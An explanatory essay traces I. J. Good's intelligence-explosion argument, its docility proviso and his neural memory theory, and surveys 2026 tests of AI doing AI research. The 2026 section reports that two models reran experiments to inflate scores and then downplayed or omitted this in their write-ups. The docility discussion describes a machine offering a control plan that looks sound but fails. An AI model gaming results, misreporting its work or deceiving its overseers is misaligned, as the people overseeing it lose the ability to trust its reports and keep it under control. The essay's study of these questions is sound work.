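# How I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine argument reached Vinge, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

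## Who I. J. Good was and how he came to the argument

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines that outdo people at intellectual work design better machines, which design better ones in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. The term comes from the British statistician Irving John "Jack" Good (1916–2009). In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he used it for what would happen once people had built an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Few people discussed the argument for the next quarter of a century, after which the paper became a founding text for people who worry about advanced AI.

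Four later writers did most to spread similar ideas. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction novelist, wrote briefly about a coming "singularity" in 1983 and at more length in 1993. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave his own account of accelerating technology in books published in 1999 and 2005. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, began publishing on the subject online in 1996, as a teenager. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit devoted to it. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who made his career at Oxford, was writing about superintelligence by 1998 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

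### Cambridge, Bletchley and after

Good grew up in London, the son of a Jewish watchmaker from Russian Poland. According to Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]*, his name at birth was Isidore Jacob Gudak. He studied mathematics at Jesus College, Cambridge, where he finished a doctorate in 1941, and he won the Cambridgeshire chess championship during those years. His chess helped him get hired at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, which often recruited chess players. One of his interviewers was Hugh Alexander, the British chess champion, whom he already knew through chess.

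He arrived on 27 May 1941 and joined Hut 8, the section under Alan Turing that was attacking the German navy's Enigma cipher. According to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, he took a nap on the floor during his first night shift, and Turing refused to speak to him until Good used his statistics to speed up the attack.

That statistical work shaped the rest of his career. Turing's method treated each clue as multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by some factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a codebreaker could add up scores, or "weights of evidence", as the messages came in. The staff scored in units called decibans, to one decimal place. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), an interview by the statistician David Banks, records Good's recollection that he proposed rounding to the nearest half deciban, which made most scores single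 digits. He worked out that the rounding threw away little information, and he thought it must have halved the work. He came out of the war a committed Bayesian, someone who treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence should revise, at a time when few statisticians accepted that view. His habit of putting a number on almost anything shows in what he later wrote about machines.

He and Turing also talked, off duty, about machine intelligence and automatic chess. In 1943 Good moved to a section under the mathematician Max Newman, which used the Colossus, an electronic machine with about 2,500 valves, to help break German teleprinter ciphers. Most engineers thought a machine with so many valves would keep breaking down, and Good admitted he had thought so too. But the Colossus worked because, as the engineer Tom Flowers knew, valves seldom fail if they are left on.

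After the war Newman took him to Manchester University, where he lectured in mathematics and contributed ideas to one of the first stored-program computers. The Guardian dates the move to 1947, but Good's curriculum vitae, which Virginia Tech (2004) hosted, lists him there from 1945 to 1948. At the time, he wrongly thought one machine would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles.

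In 1948 Good returned to secret work at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and stayed until 1959. Cox reports that while there in the early 1950s, Good said that as a pure mathematician he might have discovered something that bad people would use to do harm, whereas his work at GCHQ was pointless but harmless. He then spent three years at the Admiralty Research Laboratory and two in the United States with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research body. Next he held a fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, during which he advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In July 1967 he moved to the university now called Virginia Tech, in Blacksburg, and lived in the town for the rest of his life.

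Official secrecy and Good's standing among statisticians both bear on how people received his argument. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, the British authorities released nothing about the Bletchley machines until 1974. Someone who read Good's paper in 1965 had no way of knowing that Good had worked beside Turing and had been a main user of one of the first electronic computers. Cox judged that statisticians respected Good as very original but found his work too far from the mainstream to absorb easily.

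### What Good had already written

In the 1965 paper, the sentence that introduces the intelligence explosion cites three of Good's own earlier works, dated from 1951 to 1962. By his own account, then, the idea was well over a decade old.

The oldest work Good cited is his one-page review of a book by D. R. Hartree, published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1951. Hartree was a physicist who had built a mechanical calculating machine from Meccano, a toy construction set, and had studied electronic computing in America. He had also helped Newman win the grant for the Manchester computer, so Good was reviewing someone from his former circle. The review had room for little more than a remark, and Good left it out of Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003), a selection of his work. Still, if he was right to cite it, he had the idea within about three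 years of leaving Manchester, well before he took an interest in artificial neurons.

The 1959 reference is much more substantial and came out of a few weeks Good spent consulting for IBM in New York State in the winter of 1958–59. IBM asked him to evaluate the perceptron, a learning machine proposed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. He lectured at the company's laboratory on 17 December 1958, and IBM issued the lecture the following June as a 19-page research report.

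Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could learn, for example, to tell squares from circles without anyone programming a definition of either. In the simplest version, a grid of sensory points, each on or off, feeds a layer of "association units" through random connections. Some connections excite a unit and others inhibit it. If a unit has *x* active exciting inputs and *y* active inhibiting ones, its output is (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* is a number called the unit's value. Each association unit is wired to one of two response units, which stand for the two possible answers. The experimenter trains the machine by choosing which response unit sends back reinforcement, and reinforcement raises *v*. The machine stores what it learns in these values, spread over many units, so no single place holds a description of a square.

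In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good was not impressed by what Rosenblatt had achieved so far. It seemed to him that Rosenblatt had withdrawn all his theorems. He found it hard to tell from the publications what the experiments had shown, and had heard only a rumour of success with squares and circles. Good's list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with picking a good name and winning a lot of publicity for it.

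He liked the approach all the same, partly because it let a statistician say something about brains. He compared the brain to Zatocoding, a filing system in which each index term gets a random set of holes on a punched card and a document's card carries the holes of all its terms. The sets overlap, but with enough positions on the card a search seldom turns up the wrong document. Good suspected that the brain saves neurons in the same way, using each one in a great many different groups, as the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949. He also saw that a large random network might let engineers avoid some design problems, perhaps by copying the brain's structure without first understanding intelligence. Decades later he told Banks that the perceptron and Hebb's book had "provoked" him into writing the 1965 paper. These influences account well for the neural theory that fills most of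 the paper, but they cannot be the source of the explosion argument if the 1951 review already contained it.

Good described the explosion in the closing paragraphs of the IBM report. Once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on "how the problem is handled by the machines". He added that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

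He did not say how anyone would do that. But the sentence puts the safeguard in the machine's goals, while the better-known 1965 version relies on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. In a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) credits the 1959 report with two ideas, the intelligence explosion and the need for goals friendly to humans. (The username belongs to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.) On the need for friendly goals, the 1959 report is closer than the 1965 paper to what Yudkowsky later argued.

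In the report, Good also thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore considered ordinary programs that simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers especially important, because they would lengthen the transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt to the future situation".

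Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided it was built within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. Counting from the lecture, that gives a range of about 1972 to 1988, which was decades too early. He argued in its favour that electronic parts might soon run a million times as fast as neurons, and that evolution was wasteful compared with intelligent selection. The main argument against it was the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion by the estimate he used.

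Elsewhere in the report, Good defined learning in a way that looks, in hindsight, like another piece of the argument. He wrote that an organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to improve its procedure for reaching that aim. Its method of improving the procedure is itself a procedure, "of type II", which can also improve with experience, and so on upward. This is close to what later writers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Good used the idea only to guess at what the layers of the cortex might be doing. In the passage on the intelligence explosion, the improvement comes through engineering, with one machine designing the next.

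The third reference is to "The social implications of artificial intelligence", a seven-page chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that Good edited and published in 1962. The book was playful. In it, Good suggested that a contribution should not exceed 10 to the power 4.5*p* words, where *p* is the importance of the idea, so that an idea of negative importance would get less than one word. The book was also more widely available than an IBM research report could be. Virginia Tech's list records British and American editions, a paperback, and translations into German and French. By the mid-1960s anyone could buy Good's thoughts on the subject in a bookshop, although the book's playfulness did not encourage readers to take them as a warning.

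### Whether others got there first

If Good got the idea from someone else, the obvious candidate is Turing, with whom he had discussed machine intelligence for years. In a 1951 talk, Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. But he reached this conclusion by imagining machines that learn, and the passage lukeprog quotes does not include the step in which a machine designs a better machine. Turing is also missing from the reference lists of both the 1959 report and the 1965 paper, though this is only weak evidence against his influence, since people seldom cite conversations.

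The mathematician John von Neumann came closer in wording. In lectures of 1949 he described a "critical size" above which automata that build other automata could become "explosive", each producing offspring more complex than itself. Good used nearly the same pair of terms ten years later. But von Neumann's lectures did not appear in print until 1966, and Good may have taken the terms from his own mathematics. He had been publishing since 1949 on cascade processes, the theory of populations in which each member leaves a random number of successors. Such a population dies out if the average is below one and can grow without limit if it is above. Nuclear chain reactions follow the same mathematics, and by the 1950s many scientists were familiar with the idea. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch also described a machine that assembles copies of itself. *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that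 nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* quotes him as saying that such a machine, because it can learn, "could make other machines better adapted to its environment". Good cited other work by McCulloch in 1959, but not this.

My reading of this would be that the parts were in circulation and Good put them together.

### The date of the paper

The 1965 paper grew out of two talks. Good gave the first in October 1962, at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963, at an engineers' meeting in New York. The printed New York talk is 12 pages long, and its title refers to the use of semantics in building an artificial intelligence economically. Virginia Tech's list describes the 58-page 1965 paper as a much-expanded version of that talk. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended one in May 1964. The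 paper carries an Oxford address, but he drafted it while working for the Institute for Defense Analyses.

Academic Press published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in volume 6 of the annual series *Advances in Computers*. Good's own list of publications dates it to 1965, as do most writers on AI risk. Elsevier, which now owns Academic Press, lists the volume under 1966 in its online catalogue, and authors who copy that citation give the later year. Both dates refer to the same text, which Good had essentially finished by the spring of 1964.

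## The 1965 argument, step by step

The argument fills one short paragraph near the start of the 1965 paper. Good came back to it for a sentence or two in his conclusions and spent most of the pages between on neurons, memory and meaning. He did not number his steps, but they come apart easily:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
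2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make",
6. provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

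The definition does not imply that such a machine is possible, and the rest of the argument depends on somebody building one. The definition is also stricter than the argument needs. A machine that outdid everyone at designing machines but was bad at law or poetry would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, yet it could start the same process. People who want to know whether an intelligence explosion is near therefore test AI systems on AI research in particular.

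The phrase "even better machines" leaves a small gap in the argument. Good's definition implies that the machine can design better machines than a person can, but his argument requires it to design machines better than itself. Since people would have designed the first one, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. This reasoning mostly works, but the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and one person is unlikely to build the first machine alone. A machine could beat each of a thousand engineers and still fall short of what they could do together over ten years. Running many copies of the machine would probably close the gap, but Good did not discuss this.

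Good noticed that a machine able to design a successor might not want to. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This answers the case of a machine that is afraid of being replaced, but not that of a machine that declines for some other reason or whose owners forbid the work.

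Two of Good's conclusions require only the first ultraintelligent machine, not an intelligence explosion. A machine that far surpasses every human intellect has left human intelligence far behind before it designs anything. And if it is a better inventor than anyone alive, people have little need to go on inventing, even if it never produces a successor. The explosion adds growth with no obvious stopping point.

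### What the docility proviso requires

Good's proviso that the machine be docile limits only his claim that it would be the last invention people need to make. The intelligence explosion would still follow from his argument if the machine were not docile, but people would then need to invent at least one more thing, a way to control the machine, without its help.

To be docile in Good's sense, the machine has to know how people could control it and be willing to tell them truthfully. The explanation has to be simple enough for people to understand and carry out. If the machine designs successors, the method has to work on those too, or people have to get a new method from each generation.

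People would be relying on the machine's cooperation to find out how to secure that cooperation. Suppose the makers of two machines, one docile and one not, ask each for a plan to keep it under control. The docile machine gives a plan that works. The other has every reason to give one that looks just as good but fails when it is needed. If people cannot tell the plans apart, asking does not show them which machine they have, and the answer is useful only if the machine was already docile.

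This problem has two partial solutions. First, people can sometimes check an answer they could never have found, as when a computer program verifies a long mathematical proof. If they could check a control plan this way, its source would not matter. But a plan for controlling a mind depends on claims about how that mind will behave in new situations, and those are much harder to check. Second, the machine need only be docile "enough", and docility comes in degrees. People might manage to make a fairly weak machine docile by ordinary means, then use its advice on a stronger one. On that reading, the proviso describes how to extend control that people already have, and they must gain that initial control some other way.

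Good did not say where, and he had not said in his 1959 report for IBM either. He expected people to educate the machine partly by positive and negative reinforcement, much as they teach a child, but he proposed this as a way to teach it language and skills.

In the conclusions of the 1965 paper, Good repeated the last-invention claim but left out the proviso. He wrote there that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, because it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

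### Bowden's objection and the price of the machine

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a physicist who had sold some of Britain's first commercial computers, said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good had heard a speaker say something similar at an engineers' meeting, and he took the two remarks as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

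Good agreed with Bowden that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build that machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Bowden had priced a substitute for one worker, but an ultraintelligent machine could do what no worker can, including design its own replacement.

Good gave no argument for the factor of two. It does not follow from simply adding more components, since size alone would make whales promising candidates for ultraintelligence. Good noted a page or so later that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. The guess makes more sense if the hard part is finding the right organisation, after which a bigger or faster version is cheap. Good expected computers to be faster than the brain, which would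 leave plenty of room above the human level.

He next asked what the machine would be worth, and answered in a unit of his own. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more than any one person, and it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, so he thought a million times as much, a "megakeynes", might not be extravagant. On the other side, he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes to build it. The sum goes like this:

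- One keynes is 100,000 million pounds, or £10¹¹.
- A megakeynes is 10⁶ × 10¹¹ = £10¹⁷.
- A millikeynes is 10⁻³ × 10¹¹ = £10⁸, or £100 million.
- The outlay breaks even if the chance of success is 10⁸ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹, one in a thousand million.

The online transcription of Good's paper gives the chance that would make the spending worthwhile as "108", with a transcriber's note to check the superscript. A probability cannot be greater than one, so the figure is most likely 10⁻⁸, with the superscript formatting and minus sign both lost. At that chance, the expected return would be ten times the spending, which fits his argument, but confirming the figure would require checking the printed paper.

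A millikeynes was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. Good also estimated that a brute-force approach, simulating every neuron in a person at ten dollars each, would cost about $100 billion, some 350 times what he thought he could raise. He said even the millikeynes might be hard to get "without first building the machine".

Good had said the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, but he calculated the break-even chance as if it were positive. Suppose that a bad outcome would cost as much as a good one would bring, and let *q* be the probability that a successful machine turns out well. The expected value of success is then (2*q* − 1) megakeynes. If *q* is 0.6, the break-even chance rises from 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which hardly matters. If *q* is one half, the expected value is zero and no spending is justified. If *q* is below one half, a higher chance of success lowers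 the project's expected value. With a prize this large, almost any chance of building the machine is good enough, so the case for the project depends almost entirely on whether the machine turns out well, which is the question the docility proviso was supposed to cover.

Good wrote that the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical neurons, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. Yet he began the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

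### Why the explosion is not "unquestionable"

Good's intelligence explosion does not follow without an assumption about the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much further improvement each gain in intelligence makes possible. His paragraph contains no such assumption. A machine able to design a better one might make it only slightly better, and the next improvement might be much harder to find.

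Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs a successor that scores 120, a gain of 20. Later growth depends on how each gain compares with the one before it.

| Generation | Each gain half the last | Every gain the same | Each gain 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
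| 3 | 135 | 160 | 195 |
| 5 | 139 | 200 | 364 |
| 10 | 140 | 300 | 2,367 |

When each gain is half the last, the gains add up to 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40, so the total levels off at 140. The machines in that column keep designing better ones forever, as Good said, but there is no explosion. When each gain is 1.5 times the last, the total passes 2,300 after ten generations and keeps growing. If *r* is the ratio of each gain to the one before, the total has a ceiling of 100 + 20/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below one, and grows without limit at an increasing rate when *r* is above one.

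Good's leaving this out is a little odd, since the cascade processes he had studied for years have the same threshold. Perhaps he thought intelligence was obviously on the explosive side of it. His closest approach to an argument for that was the double-cost guess, which would mean steep returns around the human level. But the guess is about money and covers only a single step, so it is no reason to expect steep returns ten generations later, when the easy improvements have been made.

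An explosion also has to be fast, and Good's paragraph includes no estimate of how long a generation takes. At ten years per generation, the right-hand column of the table covers a century. But if better machines also work faster, the generations get shorter, and even the middle column could produce an explosion. Later writers turned these considerations into growth equations, and the philosopher David Chalmers wrote a formal version of the argument that explicitly states its assumption about returns. Yudkowsky's long paper on the question, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), opens by quoting Good's paragraph. He used the term "cognitive reinvestment" for growth that comes from using intelligence to produce more intelligence, and he treated its rate as an open problem.

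### The forecast

In his conclusions Good wrote that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. One miss cannot refute a forecast made at only slightly better than even odds, if that is what he meant, but some of the expectations behind it were also wrong. He thought large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and computers running at a billion were not common until about 2000. He also expected that what people and machines could do together by 1980 would encourage large grants, but in Britain support for AI research shrank after a critical government-commissioned report in 1973.

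In a paper on the social effects of computers, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and again put the ultraintelligent machine a few decades away. He also proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. His description of the machine has held up better than his date. He expected a very large artificial neural network that was very good at ordinary language, which fairly describes the systems that now come closest.

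### AI doing AI research in 2026

Good thought that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines working very closely together. He did not connect that stage with the intelligence explosion, but something like his loop has appeared in such partnerships, as AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. Researchers have spent much of 2026 trying to measure how well the models do this work alone and how much they speed up the people doing it.

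*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had models work alone to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The standard to match was a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on a graphics processor and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Neither model had seen the paper.

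Sol achieved at most 35% of the human technique's gain, on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and after adjusting for that and excluding the parts that broke the rules, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's staff caught this because they could read the transcripts and check the scores. This is a small example of the problem with the docility proviso, since the models' accounts of their own work were unreliable and people had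 to discover that themselves.

Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad experiments. So carrying out a known idea was still a bottleneck, as was coming up with a new one. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but they called progress "exceptionally fast" and said recent models scored far better than models would have a year earlier.

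Other tests of open-ended work had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work in November. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

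METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new results the same month. The title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, while the models stayed weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The gap probably exists because developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but cannot easily do so for tasks like choosing a research direction.

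How much AI speeds up human researchers is a separate question, and the estimates are larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main estimates. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and faster growth in computing power did not explain this. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times.

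A doubling of pace is evidence that the loop exists. Whether the loop leads to an explosion depends on returns, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) examines what the doubling implies about them. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. A model's capability comes from better methods multiplied by more computing power. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or roughly four to nine times.

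Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that AI already multiplies labour by about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. This is the returns question from the table above. Better AI does more of the research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. One doubling gives the ratio between only two periods, while an explosion requires the ratio to stay above one from each period to the next. Cotra noted that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

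Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it.

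## The rest of Good's paper: neural networks, memory and meaning

The intelligence explosion takes up so little of Good's paper partly because he was trying to reduce the cost of building an ultraintelligent machine. A neuron-by-neuron copy of a person was far beyond any budget he could imagine, so he looked for what makes the brain economical, hoping engineers could use the same methods. This led him to what he called the subassembly theory, an account of how groups of neurons hold memories and meanings.

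An early version of Good's paper seems to have had the subassembly theory in its title. Ptak (2011) reproduced the bibliography of a declassified US National Security Agency report, which lists a text by Good from May 1963, the month after he finished his first draft. The text's title begins "The Subassembly Theory of Memory and Meaning" and goes on to mention the economical construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In the published paper, the section on cell assemblies takes up 20 of the 58 pages. The abstract that now accompanies the paper says an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, then discusses the brain, without mentioning an intelligence explosion.

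### The machine he expected

Good began his case for a neural network by comparing the cortex with a computer. A computer might run a million times as fast as a neuron, but the cortex's five billion neurons, working at once, would still outpace a single fast unit by a factor of 5,000. Each neuron also has thousands of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. He concluded that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working together. Earlier in the paper he was less certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend much of its capacity on backup. A machine with reliable parts might therefore manage with far fewer operations.

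Good suggested connecting the artificial neurons by radio, with a tiny transmitter and receiver in each. Two nearby neurons on the same frequency would be connected, and reinforcement would sharpen the tuning. The machine could also use an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system.

The machine would need to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good thought the teaching would go better if the machine were something of a robot, with sight, touch and artificial limbs, because a robot's actions are concrete. He found a baby's ability to get to know the world more remarkable than anything the child learns later. If he was right, most of the difficulty would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

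### What Good changed in Hebb's theory

The theory builds on a proposal in Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). Neurons that often fire together strengthen their connections until they form a "cell assembly", a large group in which activity keeps circulating for perhaps half a second. Each assembly stands for one thing a person can have in mind, such as a word or a familiar phrase, and a train of thought is a sequence of assemblies.

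Hebb's student Peter Milner saw that if neurons could only excite one another, an assembly would keep recruiting neighbours until it filled the cortex. Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, compared the network to a nuclear reactor, where each fission releases several neutrons and the reaction holds steady only if all but one are lost. He therefore assumed that neurons tend to inhibit their neighbours. Good pictured the resulting assembly as a three-dimensional fishing net, with inhibited neurons in the holes.

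Good called his own version "Mark III". He took the idea of a control region deep in the brain from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. The more active the cortex is, the more this region damps whatever is not already firing, which stops an assembly from spreading. Assemblies then don't have to look like fishing nets, so one brain has room for many more of them. Good also proposed that when an assembly tires and breaks up, some smaller and more tightly connected groups within it, called subassemblies, go on firing, typically for about ten seconds and sometimes for minutes.

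Good saw that a brain needs some way to limit activity that multiplies, but he did not ask whether anything would slow down machines that design machines.

He estimated the size of an assembly by analogy with a punched-card filing system he had written about for IBM. Such cards allow the greatest variety when about half their positions have holes. For 20 index terms together to fill half the positions, each term must take up a share of 1 − 2^(−1/20), or about 3.4%. Good took the number 20 from the game of twenty questions. A word would then occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex, or more than 150 million neurons, each also used for many other words. He said this was not much better than a guess.

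### How recall works

Good thought that when people try to remember a name, their clues work like the index terms a customer gives a librarian. The brain must check the clues against many memories at once, because neurons are too slow to go through the memories one by one. He had some indirect evidence from a mathematical explanation of how often people use different words, which requires the effort of finding a word to grow with the logarithm of its frequency rank. The 10,000th most common word would then take four times as much effort to find as the 10th, whereas a one-by-one search would take a thousand times as much.

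In the theory, two memories are associated if their assemblies have subassemblies in common. Suppose assemblies B and C have just fired and broken up. The subassemblies they leave behind push towards the firing of any other assembly that contains them. Good wrote the push on an assembly A as

|A.B| + |A.C| − |A.B.C|

where |A.B| is the current strength of the subassemblies that A shares with B. The subtraction avoids counting twice the subassemblies that all three share. The senses and the control region add their own influence, and the assembly with the strongest total push becomes the next thought.

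This also accounts for priming, in which one thought makes related thoughts come more easily. Someone who has just thought of a ferry is partway to thinking of a fare. Milner instead proposed that some neurons receive a little stimulation without firing and stay easier to fire for a few seconds. Good preferred subassemblies but allowed that the brain might use both.

He applied the idea to people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer. If the brain has one assembly for each digit, the assembly for 6 cannot determine what comes next, because different digits follow 6 in different places. But six digits in a row may be enough. For example, 415926, near the start of pi, is followed by 5. Good supposed that each digit leaves several subassemblies that die out one after another, so those still active show which digits came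 up and how long ago. If so, a reciter who slows down too much should get lost, and the slowest pace that works would show how long subassemblies last.

The theory also limits how many clues the brain can combine. Two unrelated assemblies share about 1/900 of the cortex, or 5.6 million neurons, and each further assembly divides the overlap by 30. The limit is log₃₀(5 × 10⁹), or about 6½ assemblies, beyond which they share no neurons. This did not worry Good, since statisticians usually ignore interactions among that many factors.

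Good used the same mechanism to explain how new concepts form. People can connect "ferry" with "fare", as they do "bus", even if they have never come across the two words together. When several related assemblies are repeatedly slightly active at the same time, a new one may form that represents the whole group, such as "vehicle". People are not conscious of activity below the level of a full assembly, so the new idea would seem to come in a flash of inspiration. Good thought getting this to work was one of the most vital problems in designing the machine.

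### Small random changes

Long-term memory depends on the strengths of synapses. Good proposed that each synapse has a limited set of possible strengths. When it helps a neuron fire, it has a small chance of moving up one step, and when it goes unused for a while, it has a small chance of moving down. The stronger it already is, the less likely it is to rise and the more likely to fall. If every use strengthened a synapse, all of them would reach the maximum and the network would be useless. An assembly has so many neurons that a few random changes each time are enough. The rule would also explain why often-repeated memories become simpler and more fixed, as the weaker subassemblies drop away.

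Good suspected that sleep gives half-formed subassemblies time to consolidate, because no full assembly is inhibiting them. The machine might need to be rested too, he wrote, "but not by being switched off".

He also tried to work out how many inhibitory synapses a neuron could have. Suppose a fraction *b* of the cortex is active, and a single active inhibitory synapse is enough to silence a neuron. A neuron with *m* of these synapses avoids being silenced with probability (1 − *b*)^*m*. This probability must be at least *b* for a fraction *b* to be active, so *m* can be at most log *b* ÷ log(1 − *b*). With *b* = 1/15 the limit is about 39, but the online transcription has 52, an error by either Good or the transcriber.

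Good's conclusion holds with either number. The cortex has about 2³² neurons, so if each neuron gained one inhibitory synapse every time the cells divided, it would end up with about 31, which is under the limit. But in 1959 he had used the same coincidence to explain the number of dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, so the coincidence is probably weak evidence.

### Regeneration and the economy of meaning

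A pulse blurs as it travels down a long cable, but equipment along the way can replace it with a clean one. The equipment can do this because it only has to decide which of a few possible pulses the sender meant. Engineers call this regeneration, and Good thought that people do something similar when they listen. They decide which word they heard, and usually remember the word and forget the sound, which leaves them less to store and handle.

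Each definite decision, however, loses information. Good's remedy was "probabilistic regeneration", in which the receiver keeps the probabilities of several candidates instead of choosing one. A listener who misses a consonant, for example, can identify it from the rest of the word. Good regarded finding the meaning of a sentence as the last stage of this process, and noted that people often remember what a text meant long after they have forgotten its wording.

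To show how much this saves, Good supposed that each proposition could be stated in 100 different ways. A brain that stored every wording separately would need 100 entries for each proposition. To link two propositions, such as that the last ferry has gone and that someone needs a hotel, it would have to connect each of 100 sentences to each of 100 others, making 10,000 connections. A brain that stores meanings needs one entry for each proposition and one connection for the link. Good called the number 100 a pure guess. With *k* wordings, storing meanings reduces the entries by a factor of *k* and the connections by a factor of *k*², so even ten wordings would give a hundredfold reduction in connections. He thought the links mattered especially for long-term recall, since remembering one fact usually requires having several others in mind.

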